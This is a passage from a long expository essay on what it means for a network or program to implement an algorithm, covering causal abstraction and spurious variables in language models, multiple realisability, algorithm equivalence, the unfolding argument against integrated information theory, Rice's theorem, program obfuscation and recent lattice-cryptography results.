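The program never uses g, so gender has no effect on the verb. The linear translation p = g, q = n − 2g gives n = q + 2p, so the last line now outputs "are" if q + 2p > 0. For the subject "man", p is −1 and q is 1. If we set p to 1, its value for "woman", and keep q at 1, then q + 2p rises from −1 to 3 and the verb changes from "is" to "are", so gender affects the verb in the new description.

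We did the same with circuit M*, combining a variable that did nothing with one that controlled the output. Holding the new second variable fixed then forced the controlling variable to change.

A parasite feature combines two directions in a network's internal states. States with and without some property differ along the first, and moving along the second changes the output. Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear translation can join the two directions, even if they are unrelated, when three conditions hold. The property must separate the states cleanly, moving far enough along the second direction must reliably change the output, and the gap between the two sets of states must be large enough relative to the spread within each. A similar theorem covers rotations, a narrower class of translations, under stricter conditions.

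In practice, a translation only slightly more flexible than a rotation was enough to make the subject's gender control whether the language model pythia-1b favoured singular or plural verbs. The translation rotated a layer's states and then applied a linear map to just two of the resulting coordinates.

A more troubling case is two-digit addition, which Llama 3.1 8B, a larger language model, gets right over 99% of the time. A published benchmark includes the hypothesis that such models store a variable for whether to carry a 1. Searching with rotations didn't reveal this variable in Llama, but searching with the slightly more flexible translation apparently did. For 27 + 64, substituting the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 changed the answer from 91 to 81, as it should if Llama used a carry variable.

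Two checks suggest that Llama wasn't using what the translation found. Removing the two coordinates lowered its accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs left it at about 99.1%. This isn't conclusive, since networks sometimes compensate for a missing part. The researchers also looked for variables that nobody would expect. They used the carry information to change the answer by 1, 2 and so on up to 9, instead of by 10, and the translation succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for each amount. If the method can find all of these variables, finding the carry is weak evidence that Llama uses it.

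Deciding that a feature is a parasite takes some prior knowledge of the network. Sutter and colleagues require the two directions to be causally independent in the network's normal operation, but they don't fully define independence. They suggest looking for properties that are unrelated in the training data, such as gender and verb number, or for directions that don't interact inside the network. The second test already relies on some view of which parts of the network do what, which we were supposed to learn from abstraction.

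### How free should translations be?

Allowing more translations makes claims about algorithms survive more changes of program, but it also makes them less informative.

| Translations allowed | What follows in these examples |
|---|---|
| None, only grouping | M* doesn't implement M |
| Rotations | The search finds no carry variable in Llama |
| Rotations with a small linear step | The search finds a carry variable, but also variables that change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9 |
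| Any one-to-one translation | M* implements M, and every network that meets the five assumptions implements every algorithm for its task |

With no limits, "this network implements that algorithm" is nearly an extensional claim. For networks that meet the other assumptions, it requires only that the network computes the right function and is large enough to hold the algorithm. The claim survives almost any rewriting because it is no longer a claim about how the network computes the function.

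One reply is to allow only linear translations. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained on the same task as M in which no grouping of units revealed M's variables, but rotating a layer's states did. They note that much successful research on language models assumes that linear translations are enough. But a small recurrent network trained to repeat sequences stored each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude, which no linear translation can separate. The parasite features show that the restriction is also too weak, since linear translations find variables that networks don't use.

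The restriction also requires a starting set of variables, because a translation is linear only relative to them. The step from M* to M isn't linear if we treat the bits as ordinary numbers. But if we add bits as processors often do, with 1 + 1 = 0, then B2 = D1 + D2 + 1, which is linear apart from the added constant. So even if we allow only linear translations, we still have to choose a computational graph.

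Geiger and colleagues prefer to judge an explanation by how well it predicts behaviour on new inputs. If we think a child who solves M's task with shapes and faces is using M, we should expect her to solve it with arrows too. If she can't, she hasn't learned the general method. This test exposes the translations that failed on new names, but not every parasite feature. In another of the 2026 experiments, the researchers made a sentence's topic (food or entertainment) control whether Llama called its sentiment positive or negative, and this still worked with words that weren't used to train the translation.

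M and M* give the same outputs on all 16 possible inputs, so predicting outputs can't help us choose between them either. The difference shows up only if somebody changes the circuits. Suppose an engineer wants the second pair to count as matching only when both bits are 1. In M, the engineer only has to change the line for B2, but in M* the change has to be made to part of the line for D2. Both edits are easy here, but in a larger program, or in a network that keeps learning, the two designs could develop differently. Geiger and colleagues therefore count further learning among the things a good explanation should help us predict.

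They accept the permissive definition of implementation anyway, with any translation allowed, and treat the quality of an explanation as a separate question. They argue that we can learn from even a strange translation how to control a system in terms of the algorithm's variables, and that this is enough if we only want to explain one fixed system's behaviour on one fixed set of inputs. This position is consistent, but it means we can no longer use the word "implements" to distinguish M from M*. If we want that distinction to survive a change of program, we have to specify which variables count before translating.

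## Is there a fact about which algorithm a system runs?

Philosophers of mind have long argued about what it takes for two different systems to be in the same state, since brains don't come with labelled variables. Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1967 that mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses seem to feel pain, although their nervous systems differ a great deal. If pain were one kind of brain state, all these animals would have to share it, and so would any possible robot that could feel pain. Putnam thought it almost certain that they don't all share one. Philosophers use the term multiple realisability for the claim that one mental state can have many physical bases. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* notes that many arguments for it relied on an analogy with software, since computers with very different hardware can all run the same "copy" command.

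Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974 to psychology, economics and other sciences outside physics. To derive a law of psychology from physics, we would need a physical term to match each psychological one. If a mental state has a huge variety of physical bases, the matching term would be a long list joined by "or", and Fodor thought it very unlikely that such a list would appear in any physical law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives an example from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. Someone in the United States sees a car accident, runs to a phone and dials 9 and then 1. We can predict that the next digit will be 1, because we know what the caller saw, knows and intends. A description of neurons and muscles would cover only one of the countless ways the caller could have learned the emergency number.

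Multiple realisability also supported functionalism, which defines a mental state by its causes and effects. Some of these are other internal states. Injury causes pain and pain causes crying out, but pain also causes beliefs and desires. A functionalist can therefore hold that two systems behave alike but only one of them is in pain.

David Lewis replied to Putnam that pain could be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs, just as the winning lottery number changes from week to week. Temperature also differs physically from one system to another. In a gas it is the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but a vacuum has a temperature too, although it has no molecules.

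Multiple realisability raises a puzzle about causes. Suppose that, on some occasion, a particular pattern of neural firing is the basis of a person's pain and is enough to make her wince. The pain itself then seems to play no part in causing the wince. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim used this reasoning to argue that mental states can't cause anything if they depend on physical states without being identical to them. By the same reasoning, `u` being 4 in program A would cause nothing, because the voltages in the chip are enough to make the program output 15.

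### Red or crimson

The philosopher Stephen Yablo answers with the example of a pigeon trained to peck at targets of any shade of red and at nothing else. The pigeon sees a crimson target and pecks. The target's being crimson was enough to make it peck, but it seems more accurate to say that the pigeon pecked because the target was red.

In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo explains why. One possible cause screens off another if the effect would still have happened with the first and without the second. Redness screens off crimson here, because the pigeon would have pecked at a scarlet target too. Yablo treats redness as part of being crimson, in the sense that a crimson thing is red and something more. A cause must be proportional to its effect, meaning that no part of it screens it off and that it screens off anything it is part of. Being crimson is too specific, because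 redness screens it off. Having a colour is too general, because it doesn't screen off redness, as the pigeon wouldn't have pecked at a blue target.

Yablo compares a cause only with its own parts and with things it is part of. Without this restriction, any rival that screened off a cause would disqualify it, and only the last step before an output would ever count as causing it. In program A on the input 3, for example, v being 16 screens off u being 4, because the output is 15 whenever v is 16, whatever u is.

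*Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (List and Menzies, 2009) uses a simpler test. One property makes a difference to another if the second would be present with the first and absent without it. We check both conditions in the possible situations most like the actual one. Being crimson fails this test because, if the target hadn't been crimson, it would presumably have been some other red, and the pigeon would still have pecked.

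List and Menzies call a causal relation realisation-insensitive if the effect still occurs in some of the closest situations where the cause has a different basis. The pigeon's response to red is realisation-insensitive. They prove that if a higher-level property makes a difference to an effect, its actual basis makes no difference exactly when the relation is realisation-insensitive. So redness excludes crimson as a cause, which reverses Kim's argument.

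The result can change with the pigeon's training. Suppose the pigeon is trained to peck only at crimson, and the target could easily have been scarlet. Then being crimson, rather than being red, makes the difference. But if the laboratory's red targets are nearly always crimson, a scarlet one is a remote possibility, and both properties pass the test. List and Menzies let the standard for which possibilities count as close vary with context, so the answer depends partly on the purpose of the question.

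Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, is more lenient. He accepts that "the target's being crimson caused the peck" is true, but it leaves out what would have happened with other reds, and he thinks we should prefer causal claims that capture more of what the effect depends on. He also uses the idea of conditional irrelevance. The target's shade matters, since changing it from crimson to navy stops the pecking. But once we fix whether the target is red, changing the shade makes no further difference, so the shade is irrelevant conditional on redness.

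A complete list of shades, with the pigeon's response to each, would capture the same dependence. Woodward therefore claims only that the explanation in terms of red is no worse than the detailed one. This seems right, and it is enough for most purposes, because we can often find the short explanation when the detailed one is out of reach. (Gebharter (2023), in *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation*, argues that proportionality is the wrong measure of whether higher-level causes are autonomous, and that specificity, roughly how closely different values of the cause go with different values of the effect, is much more informative.)

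### When the middle variable is missing

The target's redness is a fact about the pigeon's input, so the claim that it made the pigeon peck is true of any pigeon with the same behaviour. Arguments about the mind usually concern something between input and output, such as the pigeon's registering that the target is red. Here are two mechanical pigeons:

```
Pigeon 1                          Pigeon 2

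red  := shade is a kind of red    peck := T[shade]
peck := red
```

Pigeon 1's hardware might store `red` as a single voltage or as any of a thousand patterns across a hundred cells. Whichever pattern occurs, all three accounts support the claim that registering red caused the peck. The pigeon would still have pecked with a different pattern for red, but wouldn't have pecked if it hadn't registered red. It also pecks if we set `red` to 1 while showing it a blue target.

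Pigeon 2 uses a lookup table with one entry for each shade, so no single variable mediates between all the shades and the peck. Nothing in Pigeon 2 registers red, even in an unusual way. Proportionality, realisation-insensitivity and conditional irrelevance protect a claim about a variable from changes in its physical basis only if the variable still exists after the change.

Woodward makes a related concession in *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism* (2023). He thinks psychology may be able to ignore most details of the brain, but accepts that its generalisations would be false if the brain's structure were different enough.

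Whether a real brain has a particular middle variable is an empirical question. List and Menzies describe experiments in which Richard Andersen and colleagues recorded neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. A program used the average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and was right 67.5% of the time. Many different firing patterns give the same average rate, so the rate is a plausible basis for an intention that can be realised in many ways. This result shows that the rate predicts the reach, but to show that it causes the reach, someone would have to change the rate and see whether the monkey reaches elsewhere.

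### A stone that runs program A

It is harder than it looks to say what counts as having a variable. Suppose we measure the temperature of a stone as the sun warms it, and interpret each reading as a step in a program:

| Time | Temperature of the stone | Read as program A on input 3 | Read as program B on input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 10 °C | x is 3 | x is 3 |
| 10:00 | 12 °C | u is 4 | w is 5 |
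| 11:00 | 15 °C | v is 16 | y is 15 |
| 12:00 | 17 °C | y is 15 | Finished |

Under these mappings, the stone has run both programs. Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 used such arguments against the idea that a system runs a program whenever its states map onto the program's states in the right order. Searle's example was a wall that runs a word processor. If walls and stones run every program, we learn nothing about a brain by finding out that it runs one.

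One reply is that the mapping covers only what actually happened. Program A would have returned 35 if the input had been 5, but we can't say what the stone would have done, because we never defined what would count as giving it that input. So we could require the mapping to hold for every possible input.

Even this is too weak. A machine could have a single dial with a position for every combination of values of `x`, `u` and `v`, and a mechanism that always moves the dial to the correct next position. The dial would go through the right sequence for every input. But no part of the machine would correspond to `u` alone, so we couldn't change `u` and let the rest of the machine respond.

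David Chalmers proposed a stricter condition in 1996. He described computations as combinatorial state automata, in which each state is a list of separate values. To implement one, a physical system must have a separate part for each value, and these parts must affect one another as the automaton's rules require. The stone, the dial and a lookup table all fail because none of them has separate parts for `u` and `v`. Under Chalmers's condition, "this system runs program A" is a claim about causal structure, and it can be false of a system that computes the same function as A.

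The condition works only if something limits what counts as a part. If we may recombine a network's units however we like, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues shows that the triviality returns. Some philosophers would therefore allow only natural parts, and others only parts that represent something. Geiger and colleagues note that we need neither restriction if we only want to control the system. Requiring parts to represent something may also be circular. Many philosophers hold that an internal part gets its meaning from its role in the system, but to know its role we may already need to know which algorithm the system runs.

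Errors raise another difficulty. Suppose a machine agrees with program A on every input except 7, where it returns 60 instead of 63. Is it running A and making a mistake, or faultlessly running another program with a special rule for 7? Taken strictly, causal abstraction supports the second description. Geiger and colleagues suggest reasons why we might still prefer the first. Program A is simpler, and a larger system containing the machine might treat 60 as an error and correct it. These are good reasons, but they concern what we want from an explanation or how the machine fits into its surroundings, and we could know everything about how its parts affect one another without knowing which description to use. (The philosopher William MacAskill has raised a similar worry against functional decision theory.)

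### Two ways to sort a list

Computer scientists face the same question when they ask whether two programs are versions of one algorithm, even though they can read both programs in full. Mergesort and quicksort both sort a list by dividing it, sorting each part by the same method and combining the results. Mergesort cuts the list in half and merges the sorted halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. Quicksort picks one item, called the pivot, separates the items smaller than it from the larger ones, and joins the sorted groups with the pivot in between.

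| | Mergesort | Quicksort, with the first item as pivot |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the list 3, 1, 4, 2 | 3, 1 and 4, 2 | 1, 2 and 4, with 3 as the pivot |
| Parts after sorting | 1, 3 and 2, 4 | 1, 2 and 4 |
| Output | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Output if we overwrite the first sorted part with 0, 5 | 0, 2, 4, 5 | 0, 5, 3, 4 |

After the intervention, mergesort still produces an ordered list because merging compares the items again. Quicksort doesn't, because it joins its parts without comparing their items. Nearly everyone considers them different algorithms, which fits the difference in their causal structure.

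The computer scientist Noson Yanofsky treats an algorithm as a set of programs that are "essentially the same". In *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017), mergesort and quicksort are different sets of programs for the same function. Yanofsky's *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* accepts that deciding which programs are essentially the same is subjective, and that each choice gives the set of algorithms a different structure. At one extreme, every program is its own algorithm, and at the other, all programs that perform the same operation are the same algorithm.

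The logician Yiannis Moschovakis offers a more definite answer. He identifies an algorithm with a mathematical object that captures a system of recursive equations. For mergesort, the main equation sets the sorted list equal to the merge of its two sorted halves. A program that sorts the left half first and one that sorts the right half first can both implement these equations, so they share an algorithm. Quicksort has different equations. But whether two programs share an algorithm also depends on which operations we choose to treat as basic. Two programs that merge in different ways can share an algorithm if merging is basic, but may not if we write out the steps of merging. If sorting itself were basic, a single equation would cover both mergesort and quicksort.

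Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) that no relation between programs suitably defines when they implement the same algorithm. One of their reasons is that people can reasonably disagree about particular cases. For example, on a sorted list of 1,023 items, quicksort makes 522,753 comparisons when it uses the first item as the pivot, but only 8,194 when it uses the middle one. Someone writing a textbook may treat the choice of pivot as a detail of one algorithm, while an engineer whose program became sixty times slower because of that choice may consider the two versions different algorithms.

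Another difficulty is that if P is the same algorithm as Q, and Q is the same as R, then P must be the same as R. Many practical versions of quicksort switch to insertion sort, which puts items into place one at a time, once a group is short enough. Suppose our lists have at most 1,000 items. A program that switches at groups of one item is ordinary quicksort, and one that switches at 1,000 is ordinary insertion sort. Raising the limit by one never seems to produce a new algorithm, but 999 such changes turn quicksort into insertion sort. We could draw a line somewhere, but no limit is a much better place to draw it than the next one.

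One response is to accept relations that capture "same algorithm" only to some degree, instead of seeking a single correct one. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) proposes a family of such relations for programs that turn bit strings of one fixed length into bit strings of another. It also defines a relation that any better candidate must refine.

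A 2025 paper with the same main title as Blass and colleagues', *When are two algorithms the same?*, replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance. It uses chains of function-preserving rewrites to compare programs that compute the same function. Two programs can then be more or less alike, so there is no need to decide exactly which programs count as quicksort. This approach suits compilers, which also apply transformations in sequence, but knowing that two programs are close isn't enough to determine which causal claims they share.

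The lack of a single correct relation is a limited problem for causal claims, because people who choose different relations can still agree about the effect of every intervention on every program. Once we choose a relation, the claims we can make about an algorithm are those that hold for every program in its group. If left-first and right-first mergesort count as one algorithm, "the left half is ready before the right" is true of only some of its programs, so we can't claim it of the algorithm. The table's claim about overwriting a sorted part can still hold for both.

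### Consciousness in an unrolled network

Under some theories of consciousness, two equivalent systems can differ in whether they are conscious. Integrated information theory (IIT) defines a number, ϕ, based on how a system's parts affect one another, and holds that a system is conscious if ϕ is above zero. A feedforward network has a ϕ of zero because its signals travel only from input towards output. ϕ is above zero in a recurrent network, where signals can return to units they have already passed through. Recurrent processing theory also requires recurrence for consciousness.

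Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, object that feedforward networks can imitate recurrent ones. For a small example, imagine a device that receives three bits, one after another, and reports whether it has seen an odd number of 1s:

```
Recurrent               Unfolded

s := 0                  s1 := i1
for each input i:       s2 := s1 xor i2
    s := s xor i        s3 := s2 xor i3
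report s                report s3
```

If we build the first version with one unit for `s`, that unit affects its own later state. The second version has three units and no loop. This is loop unrolling in hardware, with each copy of `s` matching the original at one step. Doerig and colleagues' general argument relies on theorems that both feedforward and recurrent networks can approximate any input-output function as closely as we like, so it doesn't need the intermediate steps to correspond in this way.

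The argument starts from the fact that scientists learn about consciousness from physical measurements, particularly what people report. A recurrent system and its feedforward counterpart give the same reports in every experiment, so we can tell them apart only by looking inside. But we can't assume from the start that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because that is what a theory is supposed to explain. IIT's supporters can either accept that the feedforward system is conscious, which makes their theory false, or deny it, in which case no experiment can support them.

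Doerig and colleagues illustrate this with a surgeon who replaces the part of a patient's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant. The implant sends the same signals to the rest of the brain, so the patient still says that the rain sounds like music. A supporter of IIT would have to say either that the theory is wrong or that the patient's hearing may have changed in a way no report could reveal.

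We can also go in the other direction by inserting a recurrent device with a very high ϕ into a feedforward network and adding a feedforward part that undoes its effect. The network computes the same function as before, but its ϕ can be as high as we like. By choosing the device carefully, we could build a network that reports seeing a cat but, according to IIT, experiences the smell of ham.

If Doerig and colleagues' argument works against IIT, it seems to work against nearly every theory of consciousness that requires more than the right behaviour. They think it spares theories that define consciousness by what a system does. Global workspace theory, for instance, says that we are conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it to many processes at once, and they show that a feedforward network can broadcast too. But broadcasting is also internal to the system. A giant lookup table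 could give the same reports without broadcasting anything, and no behavioural experiment would reveal the difference.

IIT's supporters don't dispute that the two kinds of network can behave alike. Their theory is about causal structure, so they expect it to give different answers for systems with different structures. *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), a blog post about a reply from IIT's defenders, reports their complaint that the argument assumes functionalism or behaviourism. They also think it is fair to use what we know about the inside of a human when comparing a human with a black box.

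This reply is right that a claim can be meaningful even if it isn't extensional. "This program stores a square" is meaningful, although no test of inputs and outputs could confirm it. But we can check for a stored square by inspecting the program, whereas after examining a brain and measuring its causal structure, we still have to know whether that structure goes with experience. Reports can help with this within one kind of system, and Doerig and colleagues accept that measures related to ϕ may help to detect consciousness in humans. But reports give us no way to extend the result to a feedforward system that makes the same reports.

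Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) go further in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, arguing that IIT cuts consciousness off from anything measurable and so leaves it with no causal power. We then couldn't trust reports of experience, although IIT starts from such reports. The lack of causal power doesn't seem to follow. The variable `u` affects program A's output even though program B returns 15 without it. Similarly, even if a feedforward system could report pain without feeling any, pain could still affect a recurrent brain's reports. The worry about evidence is harder to answer, because anyone who hears only the report "I am in pain" can't tell which of the two systems produced it.

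## Which internal steps must every program for a function share?

Programs A and B compute the same function, but neither stores the intermediate values that the other does. A lookup table has no intermediate steps, but most are far too large to build. Programs of a reasonable size and speed might still share some steps, or there might be facts we can recover from every one of them.

### Surviving claims that no algorithm can check

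The claims that survive every function-preserving transformation are exactly the extensional ones. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, implies that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether such a claim is true of it, unless the claim is true of all programs or of none. For example, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it returns 15 on the input 3.

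To prove this, we show that such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether a given program ever finishes. Turing proved that no algorithm can do that. Take any program M and put it in front of program A:

```
run M and ignore the result
run A on the input
```

If M finishes, the combined program computes the same function as A, so it returns 15 on the input 3. If M runs forever, the combined program never returns. An algorithm that could check whether a program returns 15 on the input 3 could therefore determine whether M finishes.

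If we know that a program always finishes, we can run it to find out what it returns on the input 3. But no general method can tell us whether its input affects its output. Suppose a program takes a number n, runs another program M for n steps, and returns 1 if M has finished and 0 otherwise. This program always finishes, and its input affects its output exactly when M finishes.

In 2008, Andrea Asperti extended Rice's theorem to properties that depend on both the function a program computes and how quickly its running time grows with input size. The same proof works because M, if it finishes, adds the same delay to every run of A. So no algorithm can tell for every program whether it runs in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. In *More Intensional Versions of Rice's Theorem* (2019), Moyen and Simonsen proved a more general result about classes of equivalent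 programs and applied it to memory use as well as time.

We can read A to see that it contains a multiplication, and run it to check that setting `u` to 6 makes it return 35. The conclusion in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* that programs are "completely nontransparent" is therefore too strong for claims about particular steps.

### Hiding which program went in

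An obfuscator is a compiler that makes a program hard to understand without changing its function. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues ask how much an obfuscator could hide in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010), the full version of a paper first presented in 2001. They mostly consider circuits, which are fixed arrangements of logic gates that take inputs of a fixed length.

Suppose two circuits have the same size and compute the same function. A randomized algorithm called an indistinguishability obfuscator turns each into a new circuit for that function. Given one of the new circuits, no efficient algorithm can identify the original noticeably better than by guessing. For example, we could write A and B as circuits for 32-bit integers and pad the smaller one with useless gates until the sizes match. After obfuscation, an efficient observer couldn't tell whether the original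 circuit squared x + 1 or multiplied x by x + 2. The observer could intervene on the new circuit's gates, but any efficient test would give nearly the same results, on average, whichever original was obfuscated.

Barak and colleagues describe a simple obfuscator of this kind. It goes through all circuits of the original's size in alphabetical order and returns the first that computes the same function, so it would return the same circuit for A and B. It is very slow because the number of circuits to search grows exponentially with their size.

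Researchers proposed efficient versions from 2013 onwards, and others broke many of them. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Achieve ‘Crown Jewel’ of Cryptography* (2020) reports that Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai were the first to build one using only well-studied security assumptions, although it was far from practical. An efficient obfuscator doesn't have to turn A and B into identical circuits, so an observer with unlimited time might recover the original by running the obfuscator on every circuit with every random choice until an output matched.

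### Facts that any program contains

A "virtual black box" obfuscator, as Barak and colleagues define it, would hide more than this. An efficient observer could learn from its output only what they could learn by running the program on chosen inputs. Barak and colleagues prove that no such obfuscator can work for all programs.

Their proof uses two secret strings, α and β, which we can take to be 100 random bits each. The program has two modes:

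```
mode 0, given a string x:
    return β if x = α, otherwise 0

mode 1, given a program p:
    return 1 if p returns β on α, otherwise 0
```

Someone who can only run this program will almost certainly see nothing but zeros. Getting any other answer requires guessing α or submitting a program that returns β on α, and each attempt has about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of succeeding. But someone who has the program's code can extract the part that handles mode 0 and submit it to mode 1, which will return 1. If mode 0 always returned 0, the same test would return 0. Rewriting the program can't prevent this, because the test works on any program that computes the same function.

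The method doesn't work directly for circuits, since a circuit's input may be too short to hold a description of the circuit. Barak and colleagues therefore replace mode 1 with a service that supplies α in encrypted form, performs single logic operations on encrypted bits, and returns α in exchange for an encryption of β. Someone who has the circuit can use this service to run the mode 0 part on the encrypted α, one gate at a time, and then exchange the resulting encryption of β for α. Barak and colleagues also add a secret that mode 0 releases only on the input α, which makes it possible to reconstruct the entire original circuit from any equivalent one. This takes time roughly proportional to the square of the equivalent circuit's running time. The construction works if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

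So a fact can be true of every program for a function, and easy to find in any of them, yet impossible in practice to learn from the program's behaviour. The claim that the program returns β on α is extensional, and someone with unlimited time could discover it by trying every input. But this doesn't imply that all the programs share an intermediate step. For instance, a circuit that checks whether x equals α can have the secret α built into its wiring without α ever being the value of a variable.

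These functions are contrived, but the result extends to some useful tasks. Barak and colleagues construct a digital signature scheme in which anyone who has a program for signing messages can work out the secret key, no matter how someone has rewritten the program. They also extend the result to programs that give a wrong answer on each input with some small probability.

Barak and colleagues use the same construction to test a version of Rice's theorem for circuits. The original theorem doesn't carry over directly, because we can easily decide whether a circuit returns 0 on the input 0 by running it. The circuit version is the conjecture that an efficient algorithm given a circuit can decide only those properties of the circuit's function that it could also decide by running the circuit on chosen inputs. If one-way functions exist, the conjecture is false for algorithms that have to be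 right only about circuits of a specified type, such as those with a hidden α. Barak and colleagues leave open whether it holds for algorithms that must be right about every circuit.

### Do the attacks of 2026 matter here?

Rice's theorem requires no unproved assumptions. The construction of unobfuscatable circuits assumes only that one-way functions exist, an assumption on which nearly all modern cryptography depends. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and on a shortened version of the AES cipher, but neither attack is a reason to doubt that one-way functions exist.

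Efficient indistinguishability obfuscation depends on stronger assumptions. The 2020 construction assumes that several problems are hard, including one involving elliptic curves and learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving linear equations whose answers contain small random errors. Jain, Lin and Sahai later found a version that doesn't need LWE.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice problems, the family that includes LWE. One describes a quantum algorithm for Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, versions of LWE with extra algebraic structure. According to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, its running time is quasi-polynomial, or somewhat worse than polynomial, if the problem's parameters grow in a certain way. The main claims have proofs in Lean 4, a proof checker. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced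 encryption* (2026) reports that the attack is useless in practice because it would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, thinks the new algorithm leaves plain LWE unaffected, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers*. The other three papers increased Anthropic's confidence in lattices without the extra structure, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. The new algorithm therefore doesn't undermine the 2020 obfuscator. Even without the new algorithm, a large quantum computer could break that obfuscator by solving its elliptic-curve problem.

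Obfuscators meant to resist quantum computers are less certain. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) lists several candidates, including one that depends on NTRU and a new variant of LWE. NTRU has a similar algebraic structure to Ring-LWE, though it is a different problem, so the new algorithm is a mild reason for caution about that candidate.

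*Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026) identifies another obstacle, for a quantum version of indistinguishability obfuscation. Cryptographers often prove a scheme secure by describing a method that would turn any successful attacker into an efficient way to break a simpler assumption. The paper uses an attacker with unlimited computing power and an efficient imitation that such a method couldn't distinguish from the real attacker. If the method worked with the real attacker, it would also work with the imitation, so the simpler assumption would already be false.

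An undisclosed discovery could also matter. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency urged an immediate move to stronger encryption because of weaknesses that AI companies had found. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that these weaknesses are separate from the published lattice results. thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* reports that Google and Mozilla announced the next day that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. If the discovery weakens elliptic curves in general, it might also affect the 2020 obfuscator. The slow alphabetical obfuscator would still work even if every efficient one failed.

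### Comparisons that every sort must make

Some steps are unavoidable if a program can use its data only in certain ways. Suppose a sorting program can learn about the items in a list only by comparing two at a time. To sort the list 3, 1, 4, 2, it must compare 1 with 2, 2 with 3, and 3 with 4.

To see why, suppose the program never compared 2 with 3. If we swapped those two items in the input, making it 2, 1, 4, 3, every comparison would come out as before, because 2 and 3 are both larger than 1 and smaller than 4. The program would therefore move the items the same way and return 1, 3, 2, 4, which is wrong. The same argument applies to any two items that end up next to each other in the sorted list.

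The mergesort and quicksort programs from the last section both make these three comparisons, but in different orders:

| Program | Comparisons on the list 3, 1, 4, 2 |
|---|---|
| Mergesort | 3 with 1, 4 with 2, **1 with 2**, **3 with 2**, **3 with 4** |
| Quicksort | 3 with 1, **3 with 4**, **3 with 2**, **1 with 2** |

Every sorting program that can only compare items must compare 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, but either comparison can come first. Programs that can use the items in other ways don't have to compare them at all. For example, a program written to sort different whole numbers from 1 to 4 can put each one straight into the slot with that number.

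Lower bounds on running time constrain a program's steps much less. Four items can come in 24 orders, and four comparisons can distinguish at most 16 of them. Any program that sorts by comparing must therefore make at least five comparisons on some list of four items. This bound limits how quickly a program can finish, but doesn't determine which comparisons it makes or which values it stores.

### Forced queries

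We can also force the order of the steps by making the second depend on an unpredictable result of the first. Let H be a function from n-bit strings to n-bit strings, with each value chosen independently at random. A program can obtain a value of H only by querying H, which means submitting a string and receiving its value. We give the program a string x and ask for H(H(x)).

If the program makes at most q queries, the probability that it returns the right answer without querying H at x and later at H(x) is at most (q + 2)/2ⁿ. To prove this, we choose each value of H only when we need it, and write a for H(x).

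1. Until the program queries x, we haven't chosen a, and every string is equally likely. The probability that a turns out to be x itself or a string that the program has already queried is at most (q + 1)/2ⁿ.
2. Otherwise, the program either queries a after x, as claimed, or never queries a. If it never does, we still haven't chosen H(a) when the program gives its answer, so the answer is right with probability 1/2ⁿ.

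Adding the two probabilities gives the bound. If the strings have 256 bits, a program that makes 10²⁴ queries has less than one chance in 10⁵³ of getting the answer any other way.

The order of the queries is forced only because their number is limited. Suppose H is defined on four numbers, with H(3) = 0 and H(0) = 2, and x is 3. A program that reads H's whole table from the beginning will query 0 before 3. For 256-bit strings, reading the whole table would take 2²⁵⁶ queries, so every efficient program must follow the order.

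The proof also assumes that we finish writing the program before we choose H. Otherwise, we could find H(H(x)) in advance and write a program that prints it. The proof further assumes that querying H is the only way to learn about it. Real hash functions, such as SHA-256, however, are short public programs designed to look random. Given a program that applies SHA-256 twice, someone could in principle merge the two copies and simplify the result so that the intermediate value never appears. Nobody knows a useful way to do this, but it hasn't been proved impossible.

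Barak and colleagues note that a protocol that is secure with a random function doesn't always stay secure when a hash function replaces it, though this is a common hope. Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi had constructed protocols that are secure with a random function but insecure with any actual program in its place. Those protocols were contrived, but Barak later found some that are arguably natural.

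Forced queries support some claims about interventions. Suppose we change only H's answer on the input x, so that it returns c, where c is some string other than x. Every program that works for all possible H must now return H(c). This claim survives any rewriting, because H is part of the input. But suppose we leave H alone and replace a single answer to the query x with c before the program receives it. A program that queries x once will return H(c), but another might query x twice and raise an alarm if the answers differ.

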